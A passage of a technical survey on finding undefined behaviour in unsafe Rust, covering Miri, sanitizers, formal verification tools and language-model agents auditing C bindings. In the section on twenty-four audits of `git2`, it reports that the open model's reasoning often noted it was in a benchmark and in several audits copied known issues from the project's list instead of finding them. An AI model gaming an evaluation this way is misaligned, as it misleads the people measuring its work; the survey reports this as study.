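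- the bytes form a legal value of the expected type;
- no other thread is making a conflicting access without synchronisation;
- the aliasing model in use, Stacked Borrows or Tree Borrows, permits the access.

The call `read_at(&[1, 2, 3], 5000)` reads 20,000 bytes after the start of the array, where there may be another live object. If there is, a check of the address alone would pass, but Miri still reports an error because the pointer's label belongs to the three-element array.

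Tracking initialisation exposed the bug in the standard library's `VecDeque` that could write uninitialised memory to a log. Miri can also trigger faults that would rarely occur in an ordinary run. For example, it sometimes makes a file read return fewer bytes than the program requested, even if more are available, which would expose the mistake in `read_block`.

Miri may miss bugs after a program converts an integer to a pointer, so it warns the programmer about such conversions. It may be unable to determine which allocation the pointer should belong to, so it allows access to any allocation whose address the program has previously converted to an integer.

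### What Miri finds and how slow it is

Jung and colleagues used Miri to run the tests of the 100,778 most downloaded crates, which took 11 days on a 32-core machine. About 70% of the 1.57 million tests passed. Miri reported undefined behaviour in 7.8% of the 59,136 crates that built and had tests.

That is about ten times the 0.8% of crates in which the UnsafeChecker study confirmed a bug, but the two figures measure different things. A test also runs the crate's dependencies, so one faulty library can cause reports in many crates. By default, Miri also applies Stacked Borrows, which forbids some code that the newer Tree Borrows model allows.

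Miri is very slow. In a simple benchmark that fills an array and adds one to each element, it took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as an unoptimised native program. At that rate, a test that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take 30 to 70 seconds. This is bearable for a library with small tests, but Miri may be too slow for a large application. The standard library's developers routinely run it on proposed changes.

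Threads cause a further problem because their timing varies, and each run of Miri covers only one possible order of events. Miri can repeat a program with different random choices. It found a simple data race in about 90% of such runs, but found a subtle bug in one of the standard library's locks in only about 5%. At that rate, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug. Developers have started to combine Miri with GenMC, a tool that checks every possible execution of a concurrent program if its loops are bounded. According to *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, the combination is still slow and highly experimental.

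For many projects, Miri's most serious restriction is its limited support for foreign code. Miri has its own versions of common operating system functions, but not of the many C libraries that Rust programs use. Tests in 21.7% of the crates stopped because they needed an operation that Miri does not support. An experimental mode runs C code natively and tracks which memory it touches, but does not check that code for undefined behaviour.

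### Sanitizers

Sanitizers are compiler options that insert extra checks into the machine code the compiler produces. Programmers can build a Rust program and the C library it calls with the same checks. Jung and colleagues put the slowdown at less than a factor of ten, so sanitizers are practical for programs that would take far too long to run in Miri.

AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds access and use after free. It keeps a map of the memory that the program may use, places forbidden zones around each object and delays the reuse of freed memory. The program checks the map before each access. This catches a write just past the end of a buffer, but may miss the call to `read_at` with index 5000, because that address could lie inside another live object. The map would then show the address as usable, and AddressSanitizer does not track which object the pointer came from.

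Among the other sanitizers, ThreadSanitizer reports data races and MemorySanitizer reports the use of uninitialised memory. Momeu and colleagues point out that MemorySanitizer works only if the whole program, including its libraries, has the extra checks. Some sanitizers can't run together, so thorough testing means building and running the program several times.

In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, AddressSanitizer confirmed 107 of the 213 bugs, ThreadSanitizer 24 and Miri 15. The bugs were in bindings to C libraries and the operating system, where sanitizers have an advantage over Miri, so the figures would be different for a data structure written entirely in Rust.

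Sanitizers miss faults that are no longer visible once the compiler has translated the program. In machine code, for example, a Boolean is a byte, so a sanitizer will not flag the invalid value 2. The standard sanitizers do not check Rust's aliasing rules either. Optimisations may also remove the evidence of a fault before a sanitizer can detect it. A program that passes every sanitizer can therefore still break after a compiler upgrade.

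Valgrind, an older tool, has the same weakness to a greater degree because it examines the compiled program. It doesn't require a rebuild, but it typically slows the program by a factor of 20 to 50 and generally finds fewer bugs than sanitizers.

### Aliasing faults across the foreign-function boundary

Until recently, no tool could check whether C code broke Rust's aliasing rules. For *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich built one by joining Miri to an interpreter for LLVM's intermediate code, which the C compiler generates from the C library. When the Rust program calls a C function, the LLVM interpreter runs it, but Miri still handles every memory access and applies its usual checks.

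The researchers narrowed 88,637 tests down to 9,130 that called a foreign function their tool could run. Of the 46 faults they found, 17 were violations of Tree Borrows and seven were out-of-bounds accesses. Six came from incorrect handwritten declarations of C functions. One declaration gave a parameter as a 32-bit integer, but the C function expected a size, which takes 64 bits on most current machines.

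A compression library, `flate2`, had one of the aliasing faults. The Rust Project maintains this crate, which averaged more than 130,000 downloads a day at the time. The fault took four steps:

1. Rust created a stream object and passed a mutable reference to it to a C function.
2. The C function saved the pointer in its own data.
3. Rust later changed the stream through a new mutable reference. Under Tree Borrows, this disables the pointer that C had saved.
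4. C read the stream through the disabled pointer.

The stream existed throughout, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported an error. Miri on its own would have stopped at the call into C. The researchers fixed the fault by keeping one raw pointer to the stream and using it for every access from both Rust and C.

None of the 46 faults had turned out to be a security vulnerability by December 2024, and nine were memory leaks. 61% of the tests stopped at an operation the tool did not support. The study is better evidence that such faults occur in widely used libraries than of how common or dangerous they are.

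*Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) presents CapsLock, a design in which the processor enforces a core part of Rust's aliasing rules. CapsLock found eight previously unknown violations in 10,478 tests that Miri had rejected as unsupported. Miri reported the same violations after the relevant code was rewritten entirely in Rust.

One programmer in *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation, Encapsulation* (2024) asked for "a version of Miri that could go across that FFI boundary". McCormack now leads development of BorrowSanitizer for this purpose. It uses a modified Rust compiler that marks each place where the program creates or updates a reference. A later compilation step turns these marks into calls that record what each pointer may access, and adds a check before memory accesses. C code also gets the checks if it is statically linked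 (built into the program file).

The Rust project goal for BorrowSanitizer in 2026 was to match Miri's detection of aliasing faults while running faster. In November, Momeu and colleagues still described it as under development. Early in the year, a Rust Project status update reported that it was somewhat faster than Miri on one test case but much closer to Miri's speed than to other sanitizers'. Still, *Agentic Discovery* has already used it to confirm nine aliasing violations in programs that Miri could not run because they call C.

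### Tests that never misuse the library

Miri and the sanitizers have a limit that greater speed or wider support would not remove. They report a fault only if the program they are running commits it. An unsound function commits no fault until somebody misuses it, and a library's own tests rarely do that. Here is a reasonable test for `read_at`:

```rust
#[test]
fn reads_last_element() {
    assert_eq!(read_at(&[1, 2, 3], 2), 3);
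}
```

The test passes in Miri and under every sanitizer, because this run contains no undefined behaviour. It also executes every line of `read_at`, so a coverage tool would show 100%. The hole appears only if the test calls `read_at` with an index of 3 or higher, and the author has little reason to write such a test for a function meant to receive valid indices.

*Yuga* (2023) tested Miri on 27 artificial bugs in lifetime annotations, where a signature lets the caller keep a reference for too long. Miri detected all 27 when run with functions written to exploit them, but none without those functions. MirChecker, a static analyser that needs no test programs, detected none of them either, so removing the need for tests does not guarantee better detection.

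Fuzzers are meant to supply the missing tests automatically. The simplest kind runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes or sanitizer reports. It would quickly find the hole in `read_at` if the input controlled the index. Changing data alone would not expose the holes in `replace_with` and `gather`, because the caller has to pass `replace_with` a function that panics and write an iterator for `gather` that gives a false count.

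Library fuzzers generate either calls to a library or whole programs that use it. Two of them, SyRust and Crabtree, generate programs that pass Rust's type checker and run them in Miri, and both have found new bugs. Miri is slow, which limits how many programs they can try. According to *Agentic Discovery*, fuzzers that build call sequences from function signatures also tend to exclude crates that need a C library.

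Signatures would not be enough for many of those crates anyway. The use after free in `ssh2`, for example, depends on a rule that test authors can learn only from the C source, so researchers have turned to language models for this work. Even a good fuzzer or model tests only some of the possible callers, while a proof can cover all of them.

### Which tool finds which fault

Static analysis and runtime checks work best together. The UnsafeChecker paper uses each warning to write an example of misuse by hand, then runs the example in Miri to see whether the bug is real.

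Holes in the compiler need checks other than scans for unsafe code, because safe code can trigger them. Such a scan finds nothing to flag in cve-rs, for example. Miri also checks safe code, so it flags the faulty run for issue 160525, but it misses the optimiser's mistake in issue 107975.

In the table, every result for Miri, the standard sanitizers and BorrowSanitizer assumes that somebody runs a program that triggers the fault.

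| Fault | Count of unsafe code | Static analysers | Miri | Standard sanitizers | BorrowSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or use after free in Rust | Counts the unsafe code only | Many cases | Yes | Most cases | Yes |
| Use of uninitialised memory | Counts the unsafe code only | Some cases | Yes | Yes, if all code has the checks | No |
| Invalid value, such as a Boolean of 2 | Counts the unsafe code only | Few cases | Yes | No | No |
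| Data race | Counts the unsafe code only | False `Send` and `Sync` promises | Yes, if the timing exposes it | Yes, if the timing exposes it | No |
| Aliasing violation in Rust | Counts the unsafe code only | Few cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory error inside a C library | Counts the Rust call only | No | No | Yes, if the library has the checks | Yes, if the library has the checks |
| Aliasing violation by C code | Counts the Rust call only | No | No | No | Yes, if the library has the checks |
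| **Compiler hole:** type system or borrow checker | Nothing to flag | Not designed for it | Yes, flags the faulty run | The resulting memory error | The resulting memory error |
| **Compiler hole:** wrong machine code | Nothing to flag | No | No | Possibly the resulting memory error | Possibly the resulting memory error |

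## Machine-checked proofs about unsafe code

A soundness proof must cover every safe caller. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies each step, so readers have to trust that program and the statement proved, but not whoever wrote the proof.

### What a proof of soundness has to show

For a language without `unsafe`, researchers can prove once that every program the compiler's rules accept is free of undefined behaviour. Unsafe blocks break that argument because the rules do not cover the operations inside them. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) solves this by giving each type a meaning that does not depend on the compiler's rules. The meaning determines which values belong to the type and what code may do with them. In simplified form:

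- A `bool` is a byte containing 0 or 1.
- A `Numbers`, the growable array from the earlier example, is an address, a capacity and a length, together with sole ownership of a buffer that has room for `cap` numbers, of which the first `len` are initialised.
- A function from type A to type B is code that, given any value that fits the meaning of A, causes no undefined behaviour and, if it returns, returns a value that fits the meaning of B.

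A function may use any unsafe operations as long as its behaviour fits the meaning of its type. `last` meets this condition because it reads one of the first `len` elements, which the proof may assume are initialised. `grow_by_two` can leave `len` larger than the number of initialised elements, so the proof fails at this method even though it contains no unsafe code.

Jung and colleagues proved that every rule for safe code in their model preserves these meanings. A library author then only has to prove that the library's own functions respect them, and programmers who write safe programs don't have to prove anything.

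The meaning of a shared reference has to be defined separately for each type, because a program can write through a shared reference to a `Cell<i32>` but not through one to an `i32`. While doing this work, Jung discovered that `MutexGuard` was wrongly `Sync`.

The proof is about λRust, a small language that models part of Rust, and the researchers translated the libraries into it by hand. λRust has no traits and only the strictest kind of atomic operation, although real libraries often use weaker, faster ones. It also has no unwinding after a panic. `replace_with` is sound in such a model, because its double free happens only if the program unwinds. Dreyer (2020), one of the researchers, presents the aliasing rules as a separate project.

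### Bounded checks and annotated proofs

Kani, a tool from Amazon, needs the least work from the programmer. It runs a proof harness, which looks like a test but uses symbolic inputs that stand for every possible value:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_read_at() {
    let items: [i32; 3] = kani::any();
    let i: usize = kani::any();
    read_at(&items, i);
}
```

Kani turns the program and its safety checks into a logical formula and searches for inputs that violate a check. It reports that `read_at` can read outside the array, which the ordinary test with index 2 could not reveal.

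Loops limit this method. Kani unrolls a loop a fixed number of times and also checks that no input needs more. If one does, the proof fails. Restricting the proof to short inputs can make it succeed, but it then covers only those inputs. Writing a loop invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves, removes the limit.

Other tools rely on such annotations throughout and can cover inputs of any size:

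| Tool | What the programmer adds | What a successful proof covers | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kani | A harness, and optionally contracts | Out-of-bounds access, null and dangling pointers, uninitialised memory and some overflows, within the loop bound | Does not check aliasing rules or data races |
| VeriFast | Contracts about who owns which memory, and proof hints | Undefined behaviour and whatever else the contracts state | Does not check the aliasing rules for mutable references |
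| Verus | Specifications and proof steps in a Rust-like notation | Whether the code meets its specification | Trusts the specifications of code it does not check; raw pointers need extra permission objects |
| RefinedRust | More precise types for functions and data | Whether the code fits those types, with a proof for the checker Rocq | Trusts its translation of Rust into its model |

### One unsafe function from contract to proof

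The standard library's linked list has a private function that attaches a new node at the front:

```rust
unsafe fn push_front_node(&mut self, node: NonNull<Node<T>>) {
    unsafe {
        (*node.as_ptr()).next = self.head;
        (*node.as_ptr()).prev = None;
        let node = Some(node);
        match self.head {
            None => self.tail = node,
            Some(head) => (*head.as_ptr()).prev = node,
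        }
        self.head = node;
        self.len += 1;
    }
}
```

Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, describe a VeriFast proof of this function. Without the details about memory allocation, its contract is roughly:

```text
requires  Nodes(head, tail, nodes) * len == length(nodes) * Node(node)
ensures   Nodes(head, tail, [node] + nodes) * len == 1 + length(nodes)
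```

`Nodes` means the program owns a correctly linked chain of nodes from `head` to `tail`. `Node(node)` means the program also owns the new node. The star means "and, in separate memory", so the new node must not already be in the list. Without that condition, a caller could insert the first node a second time. That node's `next` pointer would then lead to itself, and clearing the list would use the node after freeing it.

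VeriFast goes through the function with symbolic values:

1. The function writes to the new node. The contract gives it ownership of that node, so the writes are legal.
2. If the list is empty, the function sets `tail`. Otherwise it writes to the old first node, which it owns as part of `Nodes`.
3. It updates `head` and `len`.
4. VeriFast checks that the nodes now form the longer chain and that `len` matches. If the programmer had forgotten the last line, the proof would fail here.

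The proof holds for lists of any length. Callers of `push_front_node` must meet its contract, and VeriFast checks that the safe method `push_front` does. As in RustBelt, a safe method's contract may require only what Rust's types already guarantee.

The full proof covers 19 functions directly and implies the soundness of five more. It assumes that the code uses the program's global memory allocator. VeriFast needed small changes to the source, such as a different kind of loop, so another tool proves that the changed version can do everything the original can.

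### The standard-library contest

The linked-list proof came from a contest that Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation launched in November 2024. The organisers publish challenges, each specifying a part of the Rust standard library to verify, the permitted assumptions, the criteria for success and usually a reward. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) lists rewards of $5,000 for the linked list and $10,000 for `RawVec`, which manages the memory of vectors. By March 2026 there were 29 challenges, and at least 21 outside contributors had taken part. Every proposed change to the contest's copy of the library triggers a rerun of all existing proofs.

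The library has about 34,000 functions, of which about 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are safe but contain unsafe code. In 16 months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses and more than 50 VeriFast proofs by hand. The number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025, when most of the library was still unverified.

The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* explains that this plateau led Amazon's developers to build Autoharness. The tool writes a Kani harness for each library function whose arguments it can generate. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed.

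The verified functions make up about a third of the library, but 10,194 of them are safe functions with no unsafe blocks of their own. The other 1,776 are unsafe or contain unsafe code, and they account for about 17% of all such functions in the library.

Some of those results are weak. Autoharness verified 622 unsafe functions without any contract, so they passed even with arbitrary arguments, which is suspicious for functions marked `unsafe`. Cook and colleagues explain that either the function cannot cause the faults Kani checks for, or Kani does not detect the danger. For example, Kani does not check that a vector's length stays within its capacity. A harness that calls `grow_by_two` on a full array of four numbers would pass because the addition is legal. Contributors and Autoharness together have verified 989 functions against written contracts, which is the better measure of progress.

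Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they are generic. The compiler produces a separate version of a generic function for each type a program uses it with, and Kani can check only these versions. Vectors, strings and iterators are among the parts that contributors have covered only partly or not at all. Nobody has yet submitted an accepted solution for `Arc` or the atomic types.

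The contest uncovered no new memory-safety vulnerability, which Cook and colleagues credit to Rust's existing tests and Miri. The contest result is weak evidence that the library is free of such bugs, because Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several in it in 2026. Many memory-safety bugs occur in code that runs a caller's functions or trait implementations. That code is usually generic, and Autoharness skips generic code.

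The proofs exposed missing `unsafe` annotations and incorrect safety comments, which the library's developers have fixed. The Rust language team has accepted contracts as an experimental feature, so programmers can state some safety conditions in a form that tools can check.

### Proofs about compiled code

All these proofs concern Rust source code or the compiler's intermediate form of it. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem produced proofs about finished machine code, presented in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

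The researchers started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes generated input to a library. Claude wrote proofs that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing tries inputs one at a time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude did this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks.

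The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for a human to review, but nobody needs to because Rocq checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a program of 18,000 instructions whose proof took 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

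Proofs about a compiled binary do not rely on the compiler being correct, because they are about the instructions it produced. If the compiler wrongly removes a bounds check, a proof about the source still holds, since the check is still there, but a proof about the binary fails if any permitted input can make the unchecked access go out of bounds. The method also works for C, assembly and unsafe Rust, because it does not depend on the source language.

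However, each proof applies to only one binary, so developers need a new proof if they change the code or upgrade the compiler. The proof also does not rule out undefined behaviour in the source, such as an aliasing violation that happens to be harmless in that binary.

The tested programs were also simpler than most real ones. Each had a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, and ran on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most computers have x86 or ARM processors and load libraries separately. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Even the routine for comparing two strings was much harder to analyse there, with 316 instructions against 14 in the C library that the RISC-V programs used. The proof assumes a specific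 processor model and no interference from outside the program.

The most important limit for soundness is that a fuzz test is only one caller. The proof covers every input to that caller, but a Rust program may call the same library's functions in a different order. For example, the use after free in the `ssh2` crate requires two requests for the list of login methods, so a no-crash proof could succeed for a libssh2 test that makes only one. A soundness proof would have to cover all permitted sequences of calls.

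Proofs about binaries can cover security properties as well as the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the ARM machine code of libsignal, a largely Rust library from the messenger Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

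### What can be wrong although the proof checks

The easiest mistake is to prove too little. Adding one line to the harness for `read_at`, before the call, makes Kani accept it:

```rust
kani::assume(i < items.len());
```

The harness now shows only that `read_at` is correct for valid indices, and the function is still unsound. The mistake is visible in one line, but a reader who sees only "verification successful" would miss it.

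Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that AI can write proofs easily. One remedy is to test the specification itself. As part of Anthropic's project, researchers generated a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. They then ran over 1.7 million random programs in both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were known edge cases.

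A proof may also leave out part of the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified compression library written in Lean, a language that is also a proof checker. One bug was in a parser that had no proofs. Another was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

Foreign code causes similar problems. A tool that checks only Rust has to assume a contract for each C function. For the `ssh2` crate, a programmer might reasonably assume that the list of login methods stays valid as long as the session does. The unsound signature of `auth_methods` would then pass, because the programmer would have repeated the crate author's mistake. Checking the standard library raises the same problem with operations built into the compiler. Kani had no model for hundreds of them, which made many harnesses fail. A wrong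 model is worse, because it can produce a false proof instead of a visible failure.

Finally, the model of Rust may differ from what the compiler does. For example, a change to Rust's unsettled aliasing rules could invalidate proofs that are correct under today's assumptions. Source-level proofs also assume that the compiler checks callers properly and translates the program correctly, so they give no protection against compiler holes such as issue 25860. The verification tools can have bugs too, and Cook and colleagues point out that nobody has formally verified Kani, VeriFast or the solvers they use. RefinedRust and the binary proofs reduce this risk by running the finished proof through a small, heavily used checker, but that check cannot establish that the theorem describes the program people run.

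## Language models as auditors of unsafe code

To prove a binding sound, someone first has to write the foreign library's rules in a form that a tool can check. A language model can instead read the library's source, infer a rule, and write a safe program that breaks it. If the program makes a sanitizer or Miri report an error, the hole is real even if the model's reasoning was poor.

This is how agents found the 213 binding bugs described earlier, including the use after free in `ssh2`. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, for example to read a file or run a program, until it signals that its task is finished. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, by Marius Momeu and Koushik Sen, also contains a controlled experiment on how well these agents work.

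### Twenty-four audits of one crate

The experiment used `git2`, the binding to libgit2, because earlier audits had found many defects in it. Each agent worked in a container with the crate, the C source, Miri and the sanitizers, but had no scanner or fuzzer. It could read the internet, including the project's list of known issues, but could not post anything.

Momeu and Sen compared a closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, with an open one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They varied one file of guidance, which could contain four pieces:

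- **Objectives:** the crate should have no undefined behaviour, complete safety contracts and the same behaviour as the C library.
- **Hazards:** the nine ways in which bindings typically go wrong.
- **Triage rules:** each report should cover one defect, include the output of a run as evidence, and claim no more than that output shows.
- **Target:** the audit should produce at least 25 findings that follow the triage rules.

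The open model was run without guidance, with each of the four pieces of guidance alone, and with all four together. The closed model was run only without guidance and with all four. Two audits with identical instructions can find different defects, so each of the eight configurations was run three times. The 24 audits produced 838 findings and cost $87 in total.

A third model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded every finding by reading the code, the report and the stored evidence, without being told which model or guidance had produced it. It marked only one as false, a complaint about a panic that the function's documentation describes. It left nine others undecided and rated 46 as real but trivial.

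The 838 findings described only 86 distinct defects, 36 of them undefined behaviour. Of the 86, 35 were already public, so an agent could have copied them from the project's issue list. In 15 of its 18 audits, the open model's reasoning included references to taking part in a benchmark, and in several it clearly copied the listed issues before searching for others. The 51 defects that were not public are therefore the better measure of discovery.

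The figure of one false finding in 838 needs some caution, because no person graded the findings, and the grader ran no code and comes from the same company as one of the models it graded. A second grader, Opus 5.5, graded a random sample of 50 findings and rated none of them false, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Agents reran the 33 programs stored with that sample, and 31 gave the recorded result. Grades for safety contracts are less reliable. The first grader rated 14 of the 17 contract findings trivial, but the second rated 14 of them substantive.

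### What the instructions change

Without guidance, both models looked for memory errors and wrong behaviour, and neither found a new fault in an unsafe function's safety contract. When the instructions named contracts, both models found some of these faults, but never more than three per audit. This is partly because `git2` has few to find, as most of its unsafe functions share one contract. An agent later found 19 such faults in `aws-lc-rs`, which binds to Amazon's cryptography library and has many undocumented unsafe blocks.

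No audit without guidance reported unnecessary unsafe code either, but one audit with instructions to look for nothing else produced 28 findings in 56 minutes. Its patches removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, and the crate still passed its tests. An audit report may omit a kind of defect simply because nobody asked the model to look for it.

Naming some kinds of defect can also reduce what an agent finds. When the open model was told to check only three objectives, its audits found 7, 1 and 5 non-public defects, compared with 18, 0 and 14 without guidance. The target number of findings was the most effective guidance, raising the counts to 30, 30 and 22. It had no such effect on the closed model, which stopped when it considered the crate covered, even when asked for 60 findings.

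Asking a model for a set number of defects might lead it to invent some. Momeu and Sen tested this by asking both models for 25 unknown defects in `aws-lc-rs`, where earlier audits had found little undefined behaviour. In each of the six audits, the model reported one or two findings, none of them false, and stated that it had missed the target.

Giving models the triage rules improved their reports but did not increase the number of defects they found. Depending on the configuration, 17% to 51% of findings met the rules when models worked without them, compared with 74% to 81% when models had them. The main problem was missing evidence. Without guidance, Opus 5.5 stored a sanitizer or Miri report for only three of its 99 findings, although it had the tools to produce more.

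The demand for evidence also leads agents to leave out some real defects. Agents listed the suspected defects they had decided not to report. For Opus 5.5 with full guidance, 28 of 91 unreported suspicions were real, compared with 13 of 124 without guidance. Many of the real defects that agents left out lacked a program to demonstrate them. A maintainer handling the reports will probably prefer the stricter rules, but somebody deciding whether to trust a crate should also read the list of suspicions.

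### Why the study has no recall figure

Recall is the share of real bugs that a tool reports, so calculating it requires the total number of bugs, which nobody knows for `git2`. Dividing by the 86 known defects would overstate recall, because that count leaves out the bugs that all 24 audits missed.

One way to try to estimate the total number of non-public defects is to compare what two models find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. With full guidance, the closed model's three audits found 26 non-public defects and the open model's found 25, with 18 in common. The open model found 18 of the closed model's 26, or 69%. If its 25 defects are also 69% of all non-public defects, there are about 36 in total.

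That estimate is too low, since the 24 audits found 51 defects. The method assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, but both models tend to find the same easy ones and miss the same hard ones. Agreement between audits is therefore weak evidence that few defects remain.

### The arithmetic of repeated audits

Suppose that each audit has the same probability *p* of finding any given defect, and that one audit's result does not affect another's. The share of defects that *n* audits find between them is then

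1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3, one audit finds 30% of the defects on average, two find 51%, three find 66% and ten find 97%.

Now suppose that the auditor has a 0.6 probability of finding each defect in one half and can never find those in the other half. On average, it still finds 30% of all defects in one audit, but it finds 42% in two, 47% in three, and never more than half, however many audits it runs. A single audit is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

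The results for `git2` also show more overlap than the simple formula predicts. The expected values in this table assume that there are 51 non-public defects, all equally easy to find:

| Model and guidance | Found by each audit | Found by at least one: expected | Found by at least one: actual | Found by all three: expected | Found by all three: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, none | 15, 19, 28 | 41 | 32 | 3 | 10 |
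| Closed, full | 12, 18, 16 | 34 | 26 | 1 | 6 |
| Open, target only | 30, 30, 22 | 46 | 38 | 8 | 16 |
| Open, full | 14, 20, 18 | 36 | 25 | 2 | 10 |

The crate likely has more than 51 such defects, which would make the expected number found by at least one audit even higher.

Repeating an audit is still worthwhile. With full guidance, one audit by the open model found about 17 non-public defects on average, two combined found 22, and three found 25. Each audit cost $2.87, or about 17 cents per defect for the first and about $1.08 per additional defect for the third.

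Fifteen of the 51 defects turned up in only one of the 24 audits. Leaving out one audit at random would therefore have lost an average of 15/24, or about 0.6, defects, and a 25th audit of the same kind would probably have added less than one. This suggests that these two models were close to the limit of what they could find with these instructions, though `git2` may still have had many defects that they missed.

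A second model can find defects that the first one misses. With full guidance, the closed and open models together found 33 non-public defects, seven more than the closed model alone and eight more than the open one. Some of that gain comes from running six audits instead of three.

### Four ways to find logic bugs

Researchers can test an auditor by measuring how many known bugs it finds. Anthropic did this for logic bugs, which break a rule about what a program should do but often cause no crash or memory error. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the benchmark, which had 21 patched bugs: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one).

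The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug if any input produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one successful run to get credit.

In the code review, the model read the source and looked for mistakes. In the informal proofs, it tried to show that the code was correct, and each point where the argument failed suggested a bug. No proof checker verified these arguments. The other methods combined the model with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine, which explores a program's paths with symbolic inputs.

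In one set of trials, the model received only the code. In the other, it also received the rule that the code broke:

| Method | Code only | Code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Even in the symbolic execution trial, the model found the 13 bugs by reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

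In a sample of 21 bugs, the difference between finding 11 and finding 8 is too small to show that code review is better than informal proofs. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 21 is about 30% to 74%. Models may also have seen the bugs in training. Given only the code to review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models remember some of the old bugs, so some of this improvement may come from memory.

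The effect of supplying the rule is much larger, and memorization is unlikely to explain it, since both tests used the same model. Working out what the code was supposed to do was evidently harder than finding where it failed. This is encouraging for Rust, where the general rule is always that safe code must not cause undefined behaviour. An auditor of the compiler can start from that rule, as Claude did in the attempted type-safety proof that produced several dozen issues, including issue 160525. An auditor of a binding still has to discover the C library's rules, such as when it frees a buffer.

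Informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred faults in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. According to Antipov, one fault, dating from 2020, was that the verifier assumed a certain pointer could never equal zero, even when a program compared only 32 bits of it. A 64-bit pointer that isn't null can still have all zeroes in its lower 32 bits. The mistake let a dangerous memory read pass the check, and a local attacker could use it to gain higher privileges.

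Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a proof about C++ code for a blockchain exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

### Audits of widely used crates

Momeu and Sen applied the results of their experiment to the audit agent of Crustify, the system that also generates bindings. They left out the list of hazards, which had made audits more similar but no more productive, and counted only previously unknown defects towards the target. They then audited 16 widely used bindings and three programs that use them.

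The audits confirmed 269 distinct findings: 213 cases of undefined behaviour, 33 inadequate safety contracts and 23 differences in behaviour from the wrapped library. Safe code alone could trigger 191 of the cases of undefined behaviour. Of the 269 findings, 260 came with a program that demonstrated the defect, and independent agents reran these programs. The median audit cost $42, though an audit of `aws-lc-rs` took 18 runs and cost $251.

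A further audit covered the interfaces that the Linux kernel offers to drivers written in Rust. In under two hours, it found 11 cases of undefined behaviour and four inadequate contracts. Triggering any of these problems requires Rust code in the kernel to use an interface in a particular way, and there is no evidence that an ordinary program could trigger them. The audit was run only once, and another run might find different problems.

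These results suggest that agents can find bugs other tools miss, because agents don't depend on fixed patterns or a crate's own tests. The FORGE Lab's findings in Rust's standard library also came from an AI system, so the method isn't limited to bindings.

Agents also seem to raise fewer false alarms. UnsafeChecker raised about 15 warnings for each bug its researchers confirmed, whereas nearly all the agents' findings in `git2` were real. But the two studies examined different code and used different standards, and Momeu and Sen did not run a scanner or fuzzer on the same crates. An agent might miss a bug that a scanner would catch in seconds. Since scanning takes little compute and the two methods have different weaknesses, there is little reason to replace scanners with agents.

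Cost is unlikely to prevent wider use. Auditing the 24,362 crates that the Rust Foundation found to use `unsafe` would cost about $1 million at $42 per crate, though people would then have to deal with the reports.

### The load on maintainers

By 25 November 2026, Momeu and Sen had reported 78 of their 269 findings to the crates' maintainers. They had yet to report another 118 and had decided not to send 48, mostly because these were trivial or already known. Developers had independently fixed the remaining 25.

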